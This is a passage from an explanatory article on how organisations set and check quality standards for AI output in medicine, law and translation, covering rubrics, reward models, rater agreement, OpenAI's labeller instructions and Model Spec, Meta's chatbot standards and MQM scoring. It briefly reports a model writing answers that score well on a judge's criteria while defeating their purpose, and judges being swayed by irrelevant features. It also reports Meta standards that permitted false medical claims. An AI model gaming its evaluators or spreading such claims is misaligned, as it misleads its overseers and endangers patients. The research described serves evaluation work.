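# How organisations define and enforce quality standards for AI output in specialist fields

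## What a quality standard for model output consists of

A quality standard for AI output is an organisation's definition of a good output for a given kind of task, together with the means of checking outputs against it. Organisations need such standards because a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, can answer almost any request fluently, and fluency is poor evidence that a drug dose or a translated contract clause is right. A computer can check some outputs directly, for example by running code that a model has written. Most medical, legal and editorial work cannot be checked this way, so people with the relevant training have to write down what they want and judge outputs against it. People paid to judge outputs are called labellers, also known as annotators or raters.

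Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat evaluating AI output as a measurement problem, like measuring ideology or democracy in the social sciences. In their framework, someone takes a broad concept that people understand differently and narrows it to an explicit definition. Others then build instruments, such as written instructions and scoring rules, and apply them to real outputs. A further step is to check whether the scores measure what their users think they measure. Wallach and colleagues want the definition kept separate from the instruments so that users or policymakers can dispute what "safe" should mean without having to understand how outputs are scored.

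### From an aim to a release decision

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot, and management's only aim for it is that answers should be safe and helpful. A customer writes that she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. Nobody objects to management's aim, but it is too vague to apply. One pharmacist may think the safe answer is to send her to the counter and say nothing more. Another may find that unhelpful, and not especially safe if she is at home in pain with ibuprofen within reach.

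The chief pharmacist therefore writes labeller guidelines, which tell labellers how to judge outputs and settle conflicts between aims. For questions about mixing medicines, labellers should put the warning first, prefer an answer with a safer option to a bare refusal, and mark down any dose they cannot trace to an approved source. Here the source is *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, patient advice from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS advises people on warfarin not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed, because it increases the chance of bleeding. Paracetamol is safe at the lowest dose that controls the pain, although taking more than four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, for longer than a few days, may also slow clotting. The NHS last reviewed this advice in April 2022 and set the next review for April 2025, so the chief pharmacist must also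 name someone to keep the guidelines current.

Next, the chief pharmacist and a product manager turn the guidelines into a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for scoring an output. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, expect the criteria in a rubric to be explicit, organised, independent of one another and open to repeatable checking. For the ibuprofen question the list might look like this:

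| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed | Blocking |
| Gives bleeding as the reason | 3 |
| Names paracetamol as an alternative, at the lowest dose that works | 3 |
| Warns against more than four 500 mg tablets a day for longer than a few days | 2 |
| Tells the customer to check any new medicine with a pharmacist or doctor | 2 |

A blocking criterion makes the whole output fail if it is not met. Without one, an answer that permits the ibuprofen could still get all ten points from the other rows.

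The wording of each criterion in a rubric matters, particularly when the scorer is an automated judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a person. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge whose rubric requires only "helpful, factual, and clear" answers. Such a judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days. The Amazon researchers check that each criterion covers a single behaviour, contains no contradiction, depends only on material the judge can see, describes concretely what earns a high or low score, and has a clear scope. "Gives appropriate safety advice" would fail because it has no concrete conditions.

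The chain then pays practising pharmacists to act as labellers. One of them compares two answers to the customer's question. Answer A advises against ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol. Answer B is longer and warmer, and recommends taking the ibuprofen with food to protect the stomach. She chooses A. The question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer form one entry in the chain's preference data, which engineers will use for training.

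Engineers also need questions that the model never trains on, since a model could score well on questions from its training data by repeating memorised answers. Two pharmacists separately apply the rubric to sample answers to each question, and a third settles their differences. The question, its criteria and the final verdicts go into a trusted evaluation set, which might hold 300 items.

The last step is the release check, a test that a new version must pass before customers receive it. Here the chief pharmacist and the head of the product have agreed that no answer may fail a blocking criterion and that the average score may not drop. Suppose the new version averages 8.9 points against 8.4 for the old one, but two of its answers fail a blocking criterion because they permit ibuprofen. The head of the product holds the version back, the engineers work on the two failures, and the chief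 pharmacist checks whether the guidelines covered them. If an automated judge did the scoring, someone also has to allow for the judge's mistakes.

### Comparing, scoring and checking

The pharmacist who picked answer A was comparing answers. She could instead have scored each answer from 1 to 5, or marked each row of the rubric yes or no. Each method would have passed different information along the chain.

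A comparison records which of two answers is better. Labellers don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means, so a strict rater and a lenient one can reach the same verdict. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* by having 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways, with each expert covering one category of painting. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement among several rankings to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and the gap tended to be wider for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception. The same experts judged the same paintings in both formats, so the difference seems to come from the format, though judging paintings is very different from judging prescriptions.

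A comparison does not show how good either output is in absolute terms. *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that generate video with sound, therefore uses individual scores for on-screen text. If two systems both produce gibberish, a labeller comparing them may record a tie, and the data will not show that both failed. A comparison of two pharmacy answers that both permit ibuprofen would still produce a winner. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by combining formats, taking the order from the comparisons and fixing the 1-to-5 scale with paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on.

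A rating scale shows roughly how good a rater judged an answer to be, but not why. In *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions*, two experts rated ChatGPT's answer to a question about adjusting a warfarin dose. They gave it the same mark for accuracy, but one gave it 5 for clarity and completeness and the other gave it 4 because they took different views of the extra detail. The scores alone don't show that the disagreement was about length.

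Yes/no criteria record which requirement an output missed. *TN-Eval* (Shah, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared them with 5-point scales on notes of therapy sessions, some written by therapists and some by language models. Two licensed therapists judged each note under both systems. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.49 and 0.62 for the yes/no criteria and between 0.08 and 0.18 for the scales.

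The scales also missed invented content. On faithfulness to the session, therapists gave the two models' notes 4.68 and 4.90 out of 5, against 4.43 for the human notes. When they checked each sentence against the transcript, the human notes scored 87.0% and the models' notes 68.5% and 71.8%. These results call for some caution because the paper is inconsistent about whether the therapists knew who had written each note. The sentence check also makes raters go back to the transcript, so its yes/no format is probably not the only reason it caught more invented content.

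Yes/no checking doesn't record how well an answer meets each criterion, and it misses any quality that no criterion covers. A muddled, frightening paragraph could meet all five pharmacy criteria and get full marks. Some qualities do seem to suit a yes/no verdict, though. In pilot work for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), researchers tried several ways of judging whether a reply was reasonable and settled on yes or no. They concluded that if people see reasonableness as something a reply either has or lacks, making them compare two replies adds noise and lowers agreement.

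The evidence is mixed on whether automated judges should compare answers or grade them one at a time. *WebDevJudge* (2025) tested them on web development and found that comparison worked consistently better, and that yes/no rubrics beat multi-point scales for grading single answers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant features that automated judges favour, which flipped about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of absolute scores. Both results can hold, because comparison may be more accurate on ordinary outputs but easier to exploit.

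### How preference data trains a model

Pharmacists cannot review every answer the model produces in training, so engineers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the pharmacists would prefer. The reward model assigns a single number, the reward score, to each answer to a question. Training on the recorded pairs adjusts the reward model so that the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The chatbot then answers many new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and further training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A few thousand choices by pharmacists can therefore affect answers to questions that no pharmacist has seen.

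The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rate sports teams from their results:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two reward scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 point for A gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible.

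The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 imply the same probability as scores of 102 and 101, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against reading a raw reward score as an absolute measure of quality. The pharmacy chain therefore could not sensibly use an average score above 2 as its threshold for releasing a version. It needs the rubric and the evaluation set to decide whether a version is good enough to release.

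A reward model also learns its labellers' biases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that labellers may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence when the answer is wrong. Mistaken labels weaken the training signal, and a poor choice of pairs can too. If every rejected answer recommends ibuprofen, the reward model has no examples showing how a good warning about paracetamol differs from a vague one.

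### Measuring agreement

Before relying on a pharmacist's verdicts, the chain needs to know whether a second pharmacist would have reached the same ones. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of answers on which both give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

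κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge 100 answers and each passes 80.

| | Rater 2 passes | Rater 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater 1 fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 70 passes and 10 failures out of 100 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. If each had assigned their 80 passes at random, both would pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. This is "fair" on the scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. In a guide to kappa for health researchers, McHugh considers that scale too generous and treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate.

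The table also shows that at least one rater failed 30 of the answers, but both failed only 10 of those. A pharmacy wants a standard mainly to catch bad answers, and the 80% figure conceals that these raters mostly disagreed about which answers were bad. Percent agreement becomes more misleading as failures become rarer. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, raters of 110 chatbot answers to patients' questions gave identical scores 98.2% of the time on two clinical rubrics. Nearly all the scores were the same, and weighted kappa was only 0.491, with a confidence interval from about zero to 1. With so little variation in the scores, the data could hardly show whether the raters could tell a risky answer from a safe one. Kappa also has faults, since it assumes that raters guess and do so independently, and McHugh advises calculating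 both kappa and percent agreement.

Another statistic, the F1 score, measures how well a grader's yes/no rubric decisions match those of experts. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the proportion of the grader's "met" verdicts that the experts agree with) and recall (the proportion of the experts' "met" verdicts that the grader also gives). Macro F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "not met", so a grader cannot do well by marking every criterion as met.

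Even when raters agree closely, they can all be wrong, because they may misread a concept in the same way, as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) stress in *Data Annotation as Measurement*. Roy and colleagues provide some direct evidence on automated judges. They had a model write answers that would score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, then edited the criteria to close the loopholes. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement among judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519. Someone tracking only agreement would have missed the improvement, and presumably the original problem.

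### Why raters disagree

When agreement is low, the right response depends on the cause. Carelessness tends to spread errors across all labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), labellers sorted political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, by sentiment. Throughout the project they confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair, which the researchers attributed to indirect phrasing in the texts. In the later batches, confusion rose across all pairs of labels, a sign of inattentive labelling. Feedback, retraining or a change of labellers can fix inattention.

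None of those will fix an unclear instruction, which has to be rewritten, preferably before the main work starts. If a criterion requires an answer to "mention the bleeding risk clearly", one pharmacist will accept "may affect your blood" and another will not, and both are following the rule. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a pilot of about 50 samples, in which researchers answered the annotators' questions and revised the guidelines. Afterwards, all five annotators gave different labels in only about 1% of cases. That is weak evidence of clarity, because five people will seldom all differ even under vague instructions, but a pilot takes little work. Skipping it can leave labellers unpaid. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of people, when the task was probably at fault.

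Professionals can still disagree when their instructions are good and they work carefully. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) documents this among mental health experts, whose verdicts followed different clinical philosophies that averaging could not reconcile. In the pharmacy, one pharmacist may want the chatbot to state the paracetamol limit, while another holds that any dosing advice for a warfarin patient should be given at the counter. The average of their scores would represent neither view. Someone with authority has to choose between them, or the organisation has to drop the criterion from the release check.

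*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed physicians' yes/no verdicts from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases overall. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but on only 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, which is almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. Supplying the missing facts should therefore help, but probably not by much, since missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

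Most of the rest remains unexplained, partly because no physician judged the same case twice. Such retests are rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a major archive of language research reported one. The pharmacy chain could run its own retest by slipping forty old answers into next month's batch. A pharmacist who reverses many of her own verdicts is probably tired or guessing. If two pharmacists disagree and both repeat their verdicts, they either read the criterion differently or hold different views of good practice, and they can usually find out which by talking to each other.

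## Instructions to labellers at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict the next word of internet text, and the model did not reliably do what people asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used paid labellers to turn it into InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that the labellers had written. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the same kind of reward-model training that the pharmacy chain's chatbot went through.

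### Hiring and instructing the labellers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs, so it screened candidates by having them flag sensitive text, rank outputs by quality and write replies to delicate requests. OpenAI's researchers had flagged and ranked the same material, and they looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time. The researchers' own judgement was therefore the first quality standard, used to choose labellers before they read any labelling instructions. The test did not cover knowledge of medicine, law or any other profession.

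The successful candidates were trained, received detailed written instructions for each task and could question the researchers in a shared chat room. Their main task was to rank between four and nine outputs for each request. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine outputs gives 36 comparisons with much less work than asking 36 separate questions. The pairs overlap, so one misjudged output among the nine affects eight comparisons. When the engineers shuffled pairs from different requests together, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned the particular examples at the expense of the general pattern. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from each request together.

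In evaluations, labellers also rated each output from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes/no questions, such as whether it had invented facts or ignored a constraint in the request. Early on, OpenAI had labellers judge whether an output was "potentially harmful", but it dropped that question because they had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. OpenAI replaced it with narrower questions, most of which labellers could answer from the text itself, such as whether the output contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

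Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two outputs would agree half the time, so if we ignore ties this is a kappa of about 0.45, below McHugh's minimum of 0.60. Ouyang and colleagues considered the rate quite high for such a complex task, and pointed out that researchers on an earlier summarisation project agreed with one another only 73% of the time. A second group of labellers, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to have raised agreement.

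To save money, OpenAI had only one labeller judge most comparisons in the training data, so any disagreement about them went unrecorded. There is some evidence that the labellers had similar preferences. The researchers divided them into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and used the models to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. The reward models evidently learned more than the quirks of individuals, though OpenAI had selected the labellers partly for agreeing with its researchers. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and researchers, and not to "human values" in general.

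### Why the order of priorities changed

OpenAI told labellers that an output should help the user with the task, be truthful and not cause harm. These aims conflict when, for example, a user asks for something dangerous. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first while it was collecting training data. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, in the researchers' words, "this is what we really care about".

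A model that sometimes puts harmlessness above the user's request has to refuse some requests, and OpenAI would have had to decide which ones. Ouyang and colleagues left those decisions to future work, so labellers produced the training data under one standard and graded the finished model under another.

The evaluation instructions also allowed exceptions, letting labellers prefer an output that was slightly less truthful or harmless if it was much more helpful, but not in a "high stakes domain" such as medical advice, legal advice, therapy or loan applications. In borderline cases, labellers were to ask themselves which output they would want from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. OpenAI had recognised by 2022 that specialist fields need a stricter standard, but it still relied on general contractors for the often difficult task of noticing that an answer about a drug was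 slightly untruthful.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of outputs, against 41% for GPT-3. Truthfulness improved even though labellers put helpfulness first when producing the training data, presumably because an invented fact usually makes an answer less helpful too. With toxic language, however, a user's wishes can conflict with harmlessness. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but its outputs were more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, as one would expect from training on rankings that put the user's request first.

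### The Model Spec

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the draft drew on documents the company already used internally, and OpenAI intended it as guidelines for researchers and the "AI trainers" who work on RLHF. The draft set out broad objectives, firm rules and default behaviours, and illustrated them with pairs of good and bad answers.

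In one pair of answers on medical advice, the user feels dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The bad answer is "You have orthostatic hypotension", the name for a drop in blood pressure on standing. The good answer gives this as the typical cause, lists others and explains when to see a doctor. Because both answers name the same condition, a labeller can see that the bad one is bad because it is too certain.

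The Spec grew over the next two years. A version from February 2025 had a section called "Use appropriate style", which OpenAI described as default guidance on formatting and delivery. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that by March 2026 the company had graded its rules by how easily someone could override them. Neither users nor developers can override the hard safety rules. They can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity only with an explicit instruction, but hints in the conversation can be enough to override defaults on tone and style.

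In the March document, OpenAI also defended writing so much down when a capable model might work out good behaviour from an instruction to "be helpful and safe". With a written rule, outsiders can tell whether odd behaviour is a mistake or a policy, and evaluators have a list of behaviours to test. OpenAI wanted rules precise enough that, except in marginal cases, one reader could write an answer and another would recognise it as clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable. It released a set of test scenarios, Model Spec Evals, to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. It also argued that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and act more independently.

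On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired most of the detailed style guidance. Style should now adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the update to models taking more consequential actions and needing to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

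Some of the old guidance was probably no longer needed. In March, OpenAI gave the example of a rule that models should show their working before answering a difficult calculation. Newer models had learned to do this without the rule. A fixed style is also bound to be wrong for some people, since a nurse in a hurry and a student revising for an exam want different answers to the same question.

A rule to match the user's preferences is harder to check than a rule to put the answer first. Suppose a doctor asks about adjusting a dose and gets four paragraphs with the number in the third. An evaluator can see that the answer doesn't come first without knowing anything about the doctor. To judge whether the response matches the doctor's preferences, the evaluator needs to read earlier conversations and perhaps ask the doctor. Two evaluators with different ideas of what the doctor wants will disagree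 even if both read the rule correctly. A hospital that wants the dose first in every answer can still require it, but now has to write and test that rule itself.

This loss is limited. Style rules were already the weakest in the Spec, and because hints could override them, an evaluator could not always prove a breach. The firm safety boundaries and the default of objectivity remain. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so evaluators still have plenty to check.

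Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He objects to the label "style guidance" because the cuts included material on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, which he does not consider style. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This may matter more to labellers than the missing style rules, because the five values often conflict and a well-chosen example can show which should take priority. OpenAI had few precedents to follow when choosing examples, and Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on how to write these documents.

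### What loosely instructed preferences contain

If style is to follow people's preferences, the usual evidence is their choices between outputs. These choices are hard to interpret when the instructions don't say what to look for. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in answers to scientific questions. They analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, which collected judgements from 102 researchers, and 169 from ResearchQA, which used a pool of 31 PhD-level annotators. All the judges could look up the cited sources.

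Hou and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each feature of an answer affected its chance of winning, with the others held constant. In SciArena, answers that spread their citations over more sources were 1.8 percentage points more likely to win for a difference of one standard deviation, but answers with more citations in total were 3.5 points less likely to win. ResearchQA showed the same pattern, and its judges also penalised answers whose citations did not match their reference lists.

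These effects are small correlations, but they still create a problem for anyone training a model on the data, because the record doesn't show why experts preferred fewer citations. The extra citations may have been irrelevant, or they may just have made the text tiresome to read. A reward model would learn to favour fewer citations in either case, which would be a mistake if the experts objected only to irrelevant ones. Hou and colleagues conclude that the protocols for collecting such data leave the criteria underspecified, even for experts. Automated judges don't easily solve this problem. The four tested in the study could not open the sources, yet they favoured varied citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points.

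Some recorded choices may express no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research, starting with the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to have no opinion and to have answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues think labellers do this too, particularly on abstract or value-laden questions, and they distinguish four kinds of response:

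| Response | What happened | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The labeller had no view but had to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The labeller formed a view on the spot, which the wording or context could change | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The task distorted the answer, or labellers understood the criterion differently | Rewrite the task or screen the labellers |
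| Genuine preference | The labeller holds a view that survives time and rewording | Train on it |

Repeating a question can expose the first two kinds, but it won't reveal that one labeller always reads "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimated the effect of this inconsistency by removing the most inconsistent labellers from two existing datasets of human judgements. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency had therefore affected the results rather than averaging out. The new verdicts aren't necessarily right, since removing inconsistent labellers can also change which views the remaining group represents. The researchers accept that preferences are often real when one answer is clearly better and everyone understands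 the criterion in the same way.

A small retest gives an idea of how stable such choices are. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair used stored information about the person and the other did not. Their instructions were to choose the answer they would prefer to receive, with no suggestion that personalised answers were better. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same answer in 51 pairs (68%).

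With 75 comparisons, the true repeat rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 57% and 79%. The other 24 were not all reversals, because participants could also call a pair about equal. Even so, participants were judging what they themselves wanted, which nobody else knows better. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had originally marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". That gap could be chance in so small a sample, but it led the researchers to test their models only on the strong preferences. Their best model predicted 72.8% of those, close to the 73.9% that participants repeated.

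A common response to unreliable ratings is to ask labellers to compare answers instead. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether this helps. They took 720 items from a dataset published by Anthropic, each with two answers to the same conversation. Thirty-three participants from a graduate computer science course judged the items in both formats, at different times and in a different order. They rated single answers from 1 to 5, and separately chose the better of the two answers and said how much better it was. Two people judged each item.

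Agreement was about the same in both formats. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the scores from comparisons. When the researchers inferred each person's preferred answer from the ratings, kappa was 0.38, compared with 0.40 for direct choices. They found no evidence that comparisons gave better data. The difficult items were not the same in both formats, and a person's direct choice matched the one implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time.

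This seems to contradict the study of Chinese paintings, in which experts agreed more when comparing than when rating. But the painting experts judged works in a category they knew, while the students judged "quality" without a definition of it. Comparison may mainly help people who already share an idea of what they are comparing.

### The case for leaving experts free

Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately kept their instructions vague to allow personal interpretations and make the data more diverse. An organisation might reasonably do the same with experts. An experienced doctor may notice that an answer is needlessly frightening, or that it misses the patient's real worry, before anyone has written a criterion for either. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that preference data can teach models behaviour that is difficult to specify. A detailed rulebook also has the drawback of replacing the doctor's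 judgement with that of its author, who may know less about the patient.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a labeller who prefers one answer in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. OpenAI said in March 2026 that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

I find these arguments convincing for some training data and for early work, when an organisation is still learning what its experts value. They are less convincing for a release check, because a team that blocks a new version has to tell the engineers what went wrong, and the engineers learn little from hearing that doctors preferred the old one. An organisation can keep much of the benefit of free judgement by letting experts choose without fixed criteria, asking them for a short reason and the strength of their preference, and repeating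 some items without telling them. The reasons can then become criteria for the next round.

### Meta's content standards

Meta, by contrast, had detailed written rules, but they permitted the wrong things. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour by the company's chatbots when building and training them. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

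The standards allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, although they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to write a false story about a living person's health if it added a disclaimer that the story was untrue. In a medical example, a chatbot could tell someone that doctors typically treat stage 4 colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing crystals. The document described this claim as wrong but permitted it because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Another rule prohibited definitive medical, legal or financial advice in language such as "I recommend". A labeller who followed both rules could have approved the false claim about crystals and rejected a correct recommendation of surgery worded that way.

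Meta may have meant the standards only as a minimum, since the document noted that they did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable outputs. But a minimum still has to exclude what the company considers unacceptable, and Meta soon said that this one hadn't. After Reuters sent questions, Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages that allowed romantic conversations with children. A spokesman called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and admitted that Meta had enforced that policy inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to provide the updated document.

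Later in August Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. In September Business Insider reported that new guidelines for contractors prohibited romantic roleplay with minors.

Better enforcement of the original standards would not have prevented any of this. Suppose two careful labellers judge 100 medical answers under the August rules, and ten recommend crystals or an equally useless treatment. Both labellers pass all ten, as instructed. They agree perfectly, so the usual check finds nothing wrong. The reward model learns that such answers are acceptable, and if the same verdicts go into the trusted evaluation set, a chatbot that recommends crystals will pass the release check. A labeller who ignored the rules and failed the ten answers would have protected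 patients better, but would have seemed unreliable for disagreeing with the other labeller.

Someone who knows enough about the subject therefore has to judge the standard itself. The approvers Reuters listed came from legal, policy and engineering teams. An oncologist reading the crystals example would have objected at once. Wallach and colleagues argue for separating the definition of a good output from the scoring, and their argument applies here because people can see that this definition was wrong without understanding reward models. People outside OpenAI can read the Model Spec and complain about it, as Mowshowitz did within a week of the October update. Meta's standards were internal, and the company removed the passages about children only after a journalist obtained the document and asked about them.

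## Error categories and professional annotators in machine translation

Translation had written standards for judging output long before chatbots existed. In 1966 ALPAC, a US committee that reviewed machine translation, defined a method for rating how intelligible a translation was and how faithfully it followed the original. Since 2006 researchers have compared translation systems at WMT, an annual event now called the Conference on Machine Translation. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes how WMT's organisers moved from 5-point scales for meaning and fluency to rankings of competing translations, and in 2017 to a continuous scale. In all three formats, judges could give a translation a low score or rank without identifying an error in it.

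### How MQM turns errors into a score

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which two EU projects developed between 2012 and 2018, makes the judge point to each error. It is a catalogue of possible translation errors, and an organisation selects the ones that matter for its texts. *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024), a survey of ways to estimate translation quality, lists seven groups: terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions, style, locale conventions, audience appropriateness, and design and markup. Freitag and colleagues, who work at Google, used five main categories:

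| Category | Typical errors |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The translation adds, omits or misstates something, or leaves text untranslated |
| Fluency | Grammar, spelling, punctuation or level of formality is wrong |
| Terminology | A term is non-standard, unsuited to the context or inconsistent |
| Style | The wording is awkward |
| Locale convention | A date, name, address or currency has the wrong format |

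The annotator highlights the words that contain the error, known as the error span, then chooses a category and a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead readers because it changes the meaning significantly or is in a prominent place. Readers would notice a minor error but wouldn't be misled by it. Annotators can also record a personal preference as "neutral", which carries no penalty.

Each major error adds 5 points to the score of a segment (a passage of one or more sentences), and each minor error adds 1 point, except for minor punctuation errors, which add 0.1. If a segment is too garbled for anyone to separate the errors, the annotator marks it all as a "non-translation", which scores 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so a segment's score runs from 0 (perfect) to 25.

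Suppose a German contract says "Der Vertrag endet am 3. Mai" ("The contract ends on 3 May"), and a system translates this as "The contract end on 3 March". The annotator highlights "March" as a major accuracy error, for 5 points, and "end" as a minor grammar error, for 1 point, so the segment scores 6. If a second annotator agrees and a third misses the grammar error, the average of the three scores is (6 + 6 + 5) / 3, or about 5.7.

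The MQM standard recommended 10 points for a major error, but Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5, which best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. That weight suits a research competition, but a law firm may think a wrong date is more than five times as bad as a missing "s". The team also dropped MQM's "critical" severity, because whether an error is critical usually depends on what the text is for.

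Their written instructions were only a few paragraphs long. They left awkward cases, such as whether to convert inches into centimetres, to the annotators instead of writing rules for them. The annotators were professionals with experience of MQM, whereas OpenAI's general contractors had needed detailed instructions for each task.

### Professionals and crowd workers in the 2020 competition

Freitag and colleagues used MQM to re-evaluate translations from WMT's 2020 news competition, covering 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. They evaluated ten sets of translations for each language pair. People produced three of the German sets and two of the English sets. Six professional translators, all native speakers of the target language, applied MQM to each language pair, with three of the six judging each segment.

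To compare methods, the researchers had six other professionals per language pair give each segment an overall score from 0 to 6. Crowd workers did the same, but with only one score per segment. There were also the official WMT scores, which came from researchers and translators for German and from crowd workers for English. The methods ranked the human translations as follows, with 1 as the best:

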